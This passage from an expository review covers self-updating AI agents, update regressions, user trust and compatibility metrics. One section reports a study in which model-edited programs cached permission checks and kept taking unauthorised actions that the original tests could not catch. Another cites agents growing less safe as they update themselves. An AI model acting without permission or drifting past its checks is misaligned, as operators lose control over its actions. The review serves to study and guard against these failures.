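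Their comparison of batch sizes has the same weakness. Learning from 20 tasks at a time raised the validation score by 17 points, whereas batches of 10 lowered it by 14 and batches of 80 by 17. The researchers argue that small batches gave too little evidence and required more edits, each of which could break something, while large batches contained more logs than the agent could analyse properly. This explanation is plausible, but the validation set had only 35 tasks, and the unedited agent's score varied from 37% to 43% between runs.

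Code failures like these are at least easy to catch. Running a few tasks before putting the edit into use would have exposed both the mismatched name and the unreadable reminders.

### Safety behaviour that task scores miss

An ordinary task score counts completed requests, so it may count a request as a success even if the agent completed it by doing something it had no permission to do. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore separately recorded which actions each program took and whether it had permission for them.

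In their main example, a program checks its permission before every protected action. A language model edits the program to make it cheaper to run. The new version stores the result and checks again only when the version number of its access token changes. It passes all the original tests. Later, the service introduces delegated permission, which someone further up the chain of delegation can withdraw without changing that number. The edited program then keeps acting after its permission is withdrawn, while the original stops because it checks every time.

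The researchers let three language models make such edits in 72 separate histories and then introduced rules of this kind. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed to complete work that was allowed, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. All the original programs still worked. No gate using the original tests could have caught these failures, because none of the tests covered delegated permission.

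Unsafe programs sometimes kept running even after the fault was found. In a second experiment, the system kept an archive of versions and chose among them by score. In 22 of 48 histories, it kept choosing an unsafe program based on old test results, even though each of those archives contained a correct version. When the archived programs were retested under the new rules, the system chose a program that was safe on the updated test suite in all 48 histories. However, 6 of those 48 programs still acted without permission when tested on new combinations of events.

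Acceptance gates can also preserve a known fault. Many keep the current version when every candidate fails, which makes sense only if the current version is acceptable. In 14 cases, the current version and both proposed repairs failed the safety tests, so this rule kept the unsafe version in use. Reverting to the original program restored safety in all 14.

Results also depended on which version the model edited next. Of 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds in which the model edited the current version, compared with one when it edited the original each time. The gap varied between editing models and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

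Agents can also become less safe without any change in the outside rules. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls harmful changes that arise as an agent updates itself "misevolution", and describes them in weights, memory, tools and workflows. Models that trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. A workflow step as innocuous as combining several answers could also raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. Reviewing each change for harmful content would not be enough to catch these losses, so an operator also has to test how the updated agent behaves.

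### Forgetting when the weights change

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yu, Yuan and colleagues give a simple account of when this happens. Suppose an agent's weights *θ* are already at their best for its old tasks, and it takes a small training step −*ηg*, where *g* is the gradient of its error on the new tasks and *η* is the step size. Its error on the old tasks then rises by approximately

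(*η*²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*,

where the matrix *H* describes how steeply the old-task error curves upward in each direction. A step along a direction that hardly affects the old tasks does little harm, while a step of the same size along a sensitive direction does much more. The formula is only a local approximation, but it explains why a small update can still be destructive.

One remedy is to make changes to important weights expensive. During training on new tasks, the researchers added a penalty proportional to

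½ Σ *Fᵢ*(*θᵢ* − *θᵢ*,old)²,

where *Fᵢ* estimates how much weight *i* mattered to earlier tasks. They tested it on two small models that learned anatomy, biochemistry and dentistry in turn. Each model wrote out its reasoning on exam questions and then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. At the end, the models with the penalty scored between 0.1 and 1.4 points higher than those without it. These are small benefits, and the larger model's biochemistry score hardly changed.

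The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two on a model with 3 billion weights that was learning to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but caused more forgetting and more damage to the model's circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out particular computations. Reinforcement learning was slower but preserved more of the circuits. *TSRL* (2026) trains agents by combining reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations and reports resistance to forgetting.

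Another approach is to keep training on the old material. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing new training data with the base model's original data and with examples that the unmodified model generates. Developers can tailor the generated examples to abilities they want to preserve, such as following instructions. Forgetting can weaken a model's safety as well as its reasoning, according to the same report.

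These experiments used different models and tasks from the harness studies, so we can't tell whether editing weights or editing a harness causes larger losses overall. The largest losses came from harness edits, but harness losses were also easier to locate and undo.

### Self-edits that gained with little loss

In Chen and colleagues' study, GEPA did best on the domain stream, where it finished 6.2 points ahead with no forgetting. It kept all six sections of its science advice word for word and added sections for tool requests and databases, which lengthened the strategy from 4,372 to 7,621 characters. The score on complete tool requests fell by 5.5 points before the agent began learning from them, but it recovered. GEPA had no instruction to preserve old sections, and in the combined stream it compressed them.

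Much of Meta-Harness's stability came from its gate, which rejected at least half of the proposed edits in the topic and procedure streams. Interference plus forgetting totaled 0.5 points or less in these streams, but rose to 3.1 and 5.5 points without the gate. However, the gated version learned little and finished the topic stream 1.5 points below the original harness. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which tests agents while their tools, skills and fellow agents change, shows a similar trade-off. When tools and skills were added, some learning methods improved results on earlier tasks but lowered them on the new ones.

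*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with an agent that edited its own weights. The 27-billion-weight agent carried out household tasks in a text simulation. It wasted nearly half of its steps because it reached the reply length limit before choosing an action. Between periods of work, it looked for the cause in its own records and internal activity, then changed one block of weights by direct calculation, without further training. Its success rate on tasks it had not practised rose from 41.6% to 45.2%.

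This case differs from the others in two ways. The edit addressed a fault that affected almost every task, and wasted steps decreased on 98% of tasks. The agent also compared each edited version with the current one on the same practice tasks, then used a separate set of 256 tasks to check any edit it wanted to keep. In four rounds, it kept one edit and withdrew the rest. In the last round, an edit looked promising on the practice tasks but showed no improvement on the separate set.

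Even this update lowered success rates on 29% of the tasks, while raising them on 60%. When Fan and colleagues compared individual attempts, 15.5% changed from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. Many of those changes are probably due to chance variation between attempts.

Safety and efficiency can also improve together. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' main experiment, two approaches ended with fully correct programs. One ran the full set of tests on every edit from the start, and the other could return to an earlier version that passed the current tests. Both cut the cost of running the programs by more than 43% on average. This excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only a few times.

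*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar protection into the update loop. Its gate accepts an edit only if it improves results on the current batch of tasks without worsening results on recent batches. This would catch many of the reversals that Chen and colleagues observed, if the tasks needing the old behaviour were recent enough to be in the test.

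## What broken cases do to users' trust

People who use an AI system regularly stop checking it on the kinds of case where it has proved reliable. This saves time as long as the system's errors stay within the cases they still check. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, argued that an update can do harm by introducing errors where users no longer expect them, even if it reduces errors overall.

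In one example, a doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital, and so to decide who should join a costly follow-up programme. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients. Unaware of the new errors, the doctor makes some wrong decisions that she would not have made with the old version. If elderly patients were a tenth of the total and all the errors fell on them, the new version would be wrong about one in five of them.

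### Local and global compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to a user's mental model. Let *h*₁ be the old version of a system and *h*₂ the new one. Let *m*(*x*) be true if the user trusts the system on input *x*, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) be true if *u* is an appropriate action for that input. The update is locally compatible with this user's mental model if, for every *x*,

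[*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

In other words, wherever the user trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version must be right too. An update is globally compatible if the same holds whether or not the user trusts the system:

*A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

A globally compatible update has no negative flips, so it is locally compatible for every user. The candidate in the 200-task example is not globally compatible because it breaks ten tasks. It is locally compatible for someone who always did those ten tasks by hand, but not for someone who had stopped checking the agent's work on even one of them.

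Developers with many users can rarely find out what each of them trusts. Bansal and colleagues therefore suggest minimizing new errors for everyone, which is what the compatibility score measures. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) instead tailors an update's compatibility to individual users.

Ordinary retraining can fall far short of global compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, then trained new ones on 5,000. The new classifiers were better in all six comparisons, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' correct predictions.

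### The box-sorting game

To find out whether such updates hurt users, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game. The workers sorted box-like objects into defective and non-defective ones with the help of an AI assistant called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to sort the objects unaided. But workers could learn when to trust Marvin, because its errors depended on visible features. For example, it might be wrong about blue squares.

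For each object, the worker saw Marvin's suggestion and either accepted it or pressed a "compute" button. Computing always gave the correct label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The worker saw the result after each choice.

Each game had 150 objects. Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%, and halfway through, an update raised this to 85%. The researchers compared three kinds of update with a game in which Marvin never changed:

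- Same pattern: Marvin became more accurate, but the features that marked its errors stayed the same.
- Compatible: the errors shrank to part of their old territory, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares.
- Incompatible: Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

Compatible updates raised the workers' scores. After an incompatible update, scores fell, then levelled off as the workers learned the new pattern, but these workers still ended up doing worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

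Part of the gap between the incompatible update and no update may be due to the complexity of the new error pattern. Two features marked Marvin's errors before the update, and three did after it. Workers found patterns with more features harder to learn, so some might have struggled even if they had met the new pattern first. The compatible update also used three features, but a worker could ignore the third and still avoid every error. Comparing the compatible and incompatible updates is fairer because both had the same accuracy and number of features.

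### What it costs a user not to adjust

The game's payments show why average accuracy can mislead. If Marvin is right with probability *p* on some kind of object, accepting its suggestion earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is zero at *p* = 0.8, so accepting beats computing only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. Suppose an update lowers Marvin's accuracy from 95% to 70% on a kind of object where users trust it. Accepting its answer on those objects used to earn 3 cents on average and now loses 2 cents, regardless of its accuracy on other objects.

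The same payments can be applied to the 200-task example, with a task done by hand earning nothing.

| How the user decides | Earnings with the incumbent | Earnings with the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the 140 tasks the incumbent solves, and never adjusts | 560 cents | 360 cents |
| Knows which tasks each version solves | 560 cents | 600 cents |
| Accepts everything | −400 cents | −200 cents |
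| Does everything by hand | 0 | 0 |

The user who had learned exactly where the incumbent was reliable loses 200 cents, while the user who accepts everything gains 200. Bansal and colleagues' argument therefore applies to people with an accurate mental model. Someone who never had one sees roughly the change in the average, which is an improvement in this example.

How much the user loses depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, a user who never adjusts would earn 480 cents with the candidate, still less than the 560 cents they would earn with the old version. They lose money on the ten broken tasks and gain nothing from the 20 that the candidate fixes, because they still do those by hand.

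### How quickly people revise their beliefs

How long such losses last depends on how quickly users notice and adjust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and a simulated AI assistant. Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, ten times each. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. Each time, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant do it, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

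The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone begins by believing that the assistant is right with probability *p*₀, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on *S* earlier cases. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the belief should be

(*S p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

To estimate *S*, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. Believing the assistant was more accurate led participants to hand it more of the work.

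Even a user who follows the formula can take a long time to react. Suppose a user believes an agent is right 95% of the time on a type of task, as firmly as if they had seen 20 cases, and an update lowers the true rate to 70%. It will take about 30 more cases for the user's belief to fall to 80%, the break-even point in the box-sorting game. At the game's payments, those cases would cost the user about 60 cents. A user whose belief fell only half as far over the same cases would still put the agent's accuracy at 87.5% and keep accepting its work.

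The estimates changed less evenly than the average suggests. When the same researchers reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), they found that 67.3% of estimates hadn't changed at all after feedback. Those that did change moved nearly as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. An estimate was more likely to change when the result was further from what the participant had expected. So a user might carry on as before through several failures and then lose trust abruptly.

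An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that a participant learned nothing, because some may have rounded their answers or not bothered to report small changes. But participants who never changed an estimate were also less accurate by the end of a task, off by 29.5 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others.

Participants in both the game and this experiment saw the right answer every time. But a user who has stopped checking an agent's work sees few of its failures, and has no reason to revise their beliefs about the agent until one causes trouble.

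### Trusting too much and trusting too little

When an update makes an agent worse at a task, users should rely on it less for that task. But users who discover errors on tasks they had stopped checking may start to trust the agent too little on everything else.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this reaction with a betting game. A simulated system answered 60 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The questions had fictional premises so that participants could not look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The stated confidence was normally a good guide to whether an answer was right, but after the first ten questions some participants saw a run of wrong answers given with high confidence. The confidence then became a good guide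 again.

The table shows how participants did once the run was over.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Judgements correct, up to question 40 | Average bet, last 20 questions | Judgements correct, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 87% | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 86% | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 72% | 5.8 cents | 84% |

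By the last 20 questions, participants who had seen five confident errors could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet about a fifth less. They earned 158 cents after the errors, compared with 207 cents for the group that saw none. The effect of a single error on bets was small enough to be due to chance.

For the last 45 questions the system behaved as it had at the start, much as an agent would after its operator undid a bad update. The low bets suggest that restoring the old version would not immediately restore users' reliance on it. But the whole session took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

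Distrust also spread to unaffected questions. In another experiment, the system answered trivia and maths questions but made confident errors on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Biswas and colleagues found a similar spillover between tasks. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated.

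This spillover can cost more than the original fault. Under the box-sorting game's payments, a user loses 2 cents per case by accepting work that is 70% accurate and forgoes 3 cents per case by refusing work that is 95% accurate. If an update breaks one kind of task and the user also stops delegating several others, most of the loss could come from the tasks that still work.

### Whether users notice a change

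Users could adjust to an update before it hurts them if they knew about it, but they may not notice it on their own. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. For each photograph, a face-recognition model returned a list of possible matches, and the participant looked for other pictures of the same person. Each participant did this eight times. The researchers chose at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021, and didn't tell participants which one was in use.

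In the researchers' own tests, the old model returned about 378 results per search and the new one about 20. Yet participants who compared each search with the one before correctly judged whether the model had changed only 48.87% of the time, no better than guessing. They said the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't.

Participants did benefit a little from the better model without knowing about it. With the new model, they found 63% of the correct matches in their results, compared with 56% with the old one, and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. About 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model. They also rated the new model as more accurate. This doesn't contradict the box-sorting game, because the model could switch from one search to the next, so participants had little chance to learn either version's weaknesses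 and form habits that an update could upset.

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War photographs. The users knew the site had added a new model, and they could switch between it and the old one. Over two weeks they preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. One user found a match that the old model ranked second and the new model did not return. Because the old model was still available, this negative flip did the user little harm.

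These users knew about the change but misunderstood it. They had conflicting theories about which facial features each model relied on, and some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

### Whether a warning is enough

A warning could help by making users give less weight to their past experience. In the earlier example, a user whose belief was worth 20 cases needed about 30 more to notice a fall from 95% to 70%. If a warning led the same user to treat that experience as worth only five cases, about eight more would be enough. But this assumes the user knows which tasks to watch.

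In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people judge updates to an agent when warned that each one could make it better or worse. Their 280 participants watched an agent move around a grid, where it earned points for collecting some coloured balls and lost points for collecting others or stepping into lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then proposed a new version that agreed better with their corrections.

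One group then watched the old and new versions side by side on the grid where they had just made their corrections. Another group watched them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. Both groups could accept the update or keep the old version. When the update made the agent worse on average across 18 grids, only 42.0% of the first group correctly kept the old version, compared with 72.7% of the second.

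Most people still accepted harmful updates after a general warning and a demonstration on a familiar grid. The demonstration was misleading because the new version had been chosen to match corrections made on that grid, so it could improve there while getting worse elsewhere. A self-updating agent creates the same risk if it drafts an edit from a failed task and then shows the user only that task, now repaired.

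The more informative demonstration takes more work to prepare. Solomon and colleagues had to score both versions on many grids to find the one where the versions differed most. An operator would likewise have to test the agent on tasks that the update might have broken. Even with this demonstration, more than a quarter of participants' choices about harmful updates were wrong.

### How far the results apply to agents

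The harm depends on users having a good reason to stop checking. If a worker in the box-sorting game could pay *c* cents to learn whether Marvin's suggestion was right, and computed the label when it was wrong, checking would earn 4*p* − *c* cents on average, where *p* is Marvin's accuracy. This beats accepting blindly whenever *c* is less than 16(1 − *p*). At 95% accuracy, checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.8 cents.

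A worker with a check that cheap would use it every time, so a fall in accuracy to 70% would do limited damage. At half a cent per check, average earnings would drop from 3.3 to 2.3 cents per case. At 1 cent per check, the worker would earn more before the update by accepting answers without checking, but after it would unknowingly lose an average of 2 cents per case. Users are therefore safer with agents whose work they can check at a glance, such as those that make calendar entries, than with agents that write long research summaries. Software tests can also make code easy to check, but only for the behaviour they cover.

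The game is most like real use when an update breaks a kind of task that users can recognise. For example, after the prompt rewrite that made an agent ask for missing details less often, a user who had learned to send incomplete requests would run into the problem repeatedly. Other updates break tasks with no obvious feature in common. Users probably couldn't have predicted the agent's success on those tasks as precisely, so the update would leave them with less misplaced trust.

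The game may understate the harm. Marvin's mistakes came to light at once and cost 16 cents, whereas an agent's mistake may surface weeks later, after other work depends on it. The workers also faced only one update and had 75 objects to learn the new pattern from. The coding agent described earlier produced 80 versions in about two weeks. If each had gone to users, they would have had only a few hours to learn where it failed before the next one replaced it.

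Other differences could make a bad update less harmful at work than in the game. People who use an agent at work may know the subject well enough to spot a bad answer, which the game made impossible. They can also ask colleagues, correct part of an answer or go back to an older version. The ten photograph researchers had some of these advantages, and they are the only people in these studies who were using a familiar tool for their own purposes. Their experience suggests that an update does less damage when the old version is still available. But there were only ten of them and they knew about the change, so their experience can't show how often a silent update would mislead users.

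## Choosing a measure of compatibility

Researchers measure the losses from an update in several ways, and the results can differ widely. The ten broken tasks in the 200-task example are 5%, 7.1% or 20%, depending on the total they are divided by.

### Measures built from the four cells

Let *N* be the total number of tasks (200), *K* the number both versions solve (kept, 130), *B* the number the update breaks (10), *F* the number it fixes (20) and *U* the number neither version solves (40).

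| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate | *B* / *N* | 10/200 = 5% |
| Regression rate | *B* / (*K* + *B*) | 10/140 = 7.1% |
| Compatibility score | *K* / (*K* + *B*) | 130/140 = 92.9% |
| Negative flip impact | *B* / (*B* + *U*) | 10/50 = 20% |
| Backward error compatibility | *U* / (*B* + *U*) | 40/50 = 80% |
| Relative negative flip rate | *BN* / [(*K* + *B*)(*B* + *U*)] | 10/35 = 28.6% |

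Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate, which is the number of broken tasks divided by the total number of tasks. The regression rate instead divides by the number of tasks the incumbent solved. One minus the regression rate is the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) calls this score backward trust compatibility and pairs it with backward error compatibility. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble and colleagues, 2021) describes backward error compatibility as the probability that a wrong answer after the update is not new. Negative flip impact is one minus that probability, or the share of the candidate's failures that are new. Cai and colleagues introduced it in their study of models that analyse grammar and interpret voice-assistant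 requests.

The relative negative flip rate, also from Yan and colleagues, divides the number of broken tasks by the number expected if the candidate's failures fell at random. In the example, the update broke 10 tasks and the expected number is 35, so the rate is 28.6%.

### Checking the denominator

Some papers calculate the "negative flip rate" by dividing by all cases, while others divide by only the cases the old version got right. A paper's wording can be ambiguous even when its formula is clear. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes the rate as the likelihood of errors on samples the old model had classified correctly. That description suggests dividing by the old model's successes, but the paper's formula divides by all cases.

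The regression rate is the rate over all cases divided by the incumbent's success rate. In the example, that is 5% / 0.7 = 7.1%. The two rates are close when the incumbent rarely fails but can be far apart when it often does. In the Llama 3 update described earlier, the loss was 6.7% of all judgements but about 29% of the old model's successes.

A reader can sometimes work out which denominator a paper used. If both flip rates are shares of all cases, the positive rate minus the negative rate equals the change in success rate, here 10% − 5% = 5 points. A negative flip rate higher than the candidate's failure rate can't be a share of all cases, because every negative flip is one of the candidate's failures.

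### How each measure can mislead

That limit makes accurate models look good on the rate over all cases. Suppose another old version solves 190 of 200 tasks and its replacement solves 192, but all eight of the replacement's failures are new. The negative flip rate is 4% and the compatibility score is 95.8%, both better than in the main example, but the negative flip impact is 100%. A user who had learned which tasks the old version failed, and checked only those, would miss all eight failures.

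The negative flip impact has a different weakness: it can make a worse candidate look more compatible. Suppose the candidate in the main example still broke ten tasks but fixed none, so that its success rate fell to 65%. Its negative flip rate and compatibility score would stay the same, because neither formula counts repairs. Its negative flip impact would improve from 20% to 14%, because the new failures would make up 10 of 70 failures instead of 10 of 50.

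Even a candidate that changes nothing does well on these measures. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model brings the negative flip rate to zero without correcting any errors. Evaluators therefore need to consider compatibility together with the success rate.

The mix of test tasks matters too. The next table shows how adding 200 tasks that neither version can solve, or 200 that both solve easily, affects the measures. The update breaks the same ten tasks in each case.

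| Measure | Original 200 tasks | With 200 impossible tasks added | With 200 easy tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Regression rate | 7.1% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| Negative flip impact | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Relative negative flip rate | 28.6% | 11.4% | 23.5% |

The regression rate is therefore the safer choice when a test set contains many tasks beyond the agent's ability. Adding easy tasks still lowers the rate, so two updates can be compared fairly only if both ran on the same tasks.

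Changing the unit of counting can make regressions look worse on one measure and better on another. Cai and colleagues retrained a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, and changed only the random seed. When they counted whole sentences, 3.67% flipped from right to wrong, and these made up 10% of the new parser's errors. When they counted individual words, only 1.55% flipped, but these made up 19% of the errors. Word flips formed the larger share because word errors were much rarer overall: the parser analysed about 92% of words correctly but only 64% of sentences without any mistake. An agent's operator faces the same choice between counting whole tasks and counting the separate parts of each task.

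The relative negative flip rate helps separate an update's compatibility from its accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' image tests, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 gave a negative flip rate about a quarter lower than replacing it with a retrained copy. The relative rate was only about a ninth lower (27.1% instead of 30.5%), so more than half of the improvement came from ResNet-50 making fewer errors. The relative rate helps researchers compare update methods, but users are affected by all the tasks they lose, including those that would be expected to break by chance.

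### Losses concentrated in one kind of task

An overall rate can hide a severe loss in a small group. Bertran and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of men and women with and without it, giving extra weight to whichever of these four groups had the most errors. The classifier was 90% to 94% accurate in every group. They then added photographs from a single group and trained a new classifier for average accuracy alone, repeating this with different groups. On average across these repeats, 48% of the images in the worst-hit group went from right to wrong, and almost none did in the least affected group.

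In the 200-task example, suppose that 20 of the incumbent's successes are travel bookings and that all ten broken tasks are among them. The overall regression rate is 7.1%, but the rate is 50% for bookings and zero for everything else. Reporting the rate for each kind of task would show this difference, though the estimate is rough when a group has only a few tasks.

### When one wrong answer replaces another

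Ordinary flip counts leave out cases that both versions get wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues that consistency matters in these cases too, because users may have found ways to cope with familiar mistakes. It defines a wider rate that counts every case where the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one. This includes all ordinary negative flips, since a wrong answer always differs from a right one. If 15 of the 40 tasks that neither version solves now fail with a different answer, adding them to the 10 negative flips gives a wider rate of (10 + 15)/200 = 12.5%.

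Träuble and colleagues instead assume such changes are harmless. This is reasonable if the user discards every wrong answer, but not if the answers lead to different actions. An agent that used to stop and report that it couldn't find a flight does more harm if it now books the wrong one. But the wider rate would also count the opposite change, from a wrong booking to an honest report of failure, as a loss.

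The measure was designed for multiple-choice questions, where it is obvious whether two answers differ, but two failed research reports will almost never have the same wording. For an agent, it makes more sense to sort failures into kinds, such as giving up, returning a wrong result or taking a forbidden action, and then count changes from a less harmful kind to a more harmful one.

### Outputs with a grade instead of a pass mark

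For work such as summaries, where quality varies by degree, Echterhoff and colleagues compare each output's score before and after the update. Let *Dᵢ* be the new score minus the old one for case *i*. They report the share of cases with *Dᵢ* < 0 and the average size of those falls, and do the same for the rises. The overall change in the average score is then

(share that rose × average rise) − (share that fell × average fall).

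Suppose an agent writes 200 reports, each scored from 0 to 1. After an update, 120 scores rise by an average of 0.05 and 60 fall by an average of 0.08. The average score goes up by 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.006, which looks like no change, although 30% of the reports got worse.

Even the average fall can hide a serious problem. An average of 0.08 could mean that all 60 reports fell by 0.08, or that 50 fell by 0.01 and the other ten by 0.43. Listing the largest falls would show which happened.

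Another option is to turn grades back into passes and failures. *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method* (Matsuno, 2024) counts a numerical prediction as correct if its squared error is within a tolerance, which the experiments set at the old model's average squared error. A cut-off makes the flip measures usable again, but it ignores the size of a drop. With a pass mark of 0.70, a fall from 0.71 to 0.69 is a negative flip, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.72 isn't.

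### Changes in cost, steps and tools

An agent can keep giving the right answer and still become worse to use, like the coding agent whose success rate stayed at 96% while each task took 79% longer. An operator can count such losses by adding a condition to the definition of success. Suppose 13 of the 130 tasks both versions solve now take more than twice as long as before. If success requires finishing within twice the old time, the candidate keeps only 117 of the incumbent's 140 successes, and the compatibility score drops from 92.9% to 83.6%.

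Research on image classifiers shows why each property needs its own count. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied robustness, a classifier's ability to withstand tiny changes an attacker makes to an image to fool it. They counted a loss when their attacks on an image failed against the old classifier but fooled the new one. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of images showed such a loss. Very few of these images were also ordinary negative flips.

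Improving one measure can make the other much worse. Angioni and colleagues tested the training method that Yan and colleagues designed to prevent ordinary negative flips. Over ten updates, it lowered the ordinary flip rate by an average of 1.6 points compared with simply switching models, but raised the rate of robustness losses by 11 points. Similarly, an operator who chooses agent updates only by how well they preserve correct answers could end up with an agent that is slower or less careful about permissions.

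How an agent reaches an answer is harder to judge. To measure whether two models make predictions for the same reasons, Matsuno compares the input features that most influenced each prediction. The comparison covers only cases both models get right, because preserving the explanation of a mistake has little value. An operator could compare the sources an agent consults in the same way. If each version uses four sources on a task and three are the same, the agreement is 75%.

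Low agreement is best treated as a reason to look at the task, not as proof that something broke, since a new route may be just as good. The exception is when the old route included a required step, such as asking for approval before a payment.

### Weighting by use, reliance and severity

All the flip counts treat a misspelt chart label and a payment to the wrong account as one loss each. They also give a task that someone runs every day the same weight as one that nobody has run for a year.

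Bansal and colleagues' local compatibility is a simple form of weighting, because it considers only the inputs on which a particular user trusts the system. If a user relies on the agent for 50 of the 140 tasks the incumbent solves, including the ten that break, the compatibility score for that user is 40/50 = 80%. For a user who relies on 50 of the other 90 tasks, the score is 100%.

A fuller version gives each task *i* a weight

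*wᵢ* = *fᵢ* × *rᵢ* × *sᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is how often people use the agent for the task, *rᵢ* is the share of results they use without checking, and *sᵢ* is the cost of a failure that nobody catches. The extra harm from an update is the total weight of the tasks it breaks minus the total weight of the tasks it fixes.

The next table applies this to the 200-task example, using invented figures and assuming that each version always solves or always fails a given task.

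| | 20 fixed tasks | 10 broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of each task per month | 6 | 9 |
| Failures per month | 120 avoided | 90 added |
| Share of results used unchecked | 25% | 80% |
| Unchecked failures per month | 30 avoided | 72 added |
| Cost of an unchecked failure | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total per month | 600 minutes saved | 2,160 minutes lost |

The candidate solves ten more tasks than the incumbent and, when tasks are weighted by frequency, fails 30 fewer times a month. Accounting for reliance puts the incumbent ahead, because users had largely stopped checking results on the tasks it solved but still checked most results on the tasks it failed. When severity is also included, users lose 1,560 minutes, or 26 hours, a month to the update.

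Reliance is the hardest quantity to estimate. Usage logs show how often people run a task, but a user who accepts a result without editing it may have checked it carefully. It therefore helps to calculate how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the verdict. Here the candidate would be better only if users left fewer than 22% of results on the broken tasks unchecked, compared with the assumed 80%. Users might eventually check that often as they learn about the new failures, so the calculation applies to the period soon after the update. It also omits the work users save once they start delegating the 20 fixed tasks.

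Someone eager to release an update could lower the severity weights for whatever it broke, so the team should set the weights before it sees the results. In a weighted total, hundreds of small repairs can also outweigh one disastrous loss, so the team should list severe losses separately, whatever the total.

### Generalised measures

*A Generalized Backward Compatibility Metric* (Sakai, 2022) tries to improve on basic flip counts by treating the trust, error and flip measures as versions of a single measure. Sakai also proved a bound on the error, on new data, of models trained with this measure. It is mainly useful to people who train models, because one method works for several definitions of compatibility. An operator still has to decide which definition suits the users.

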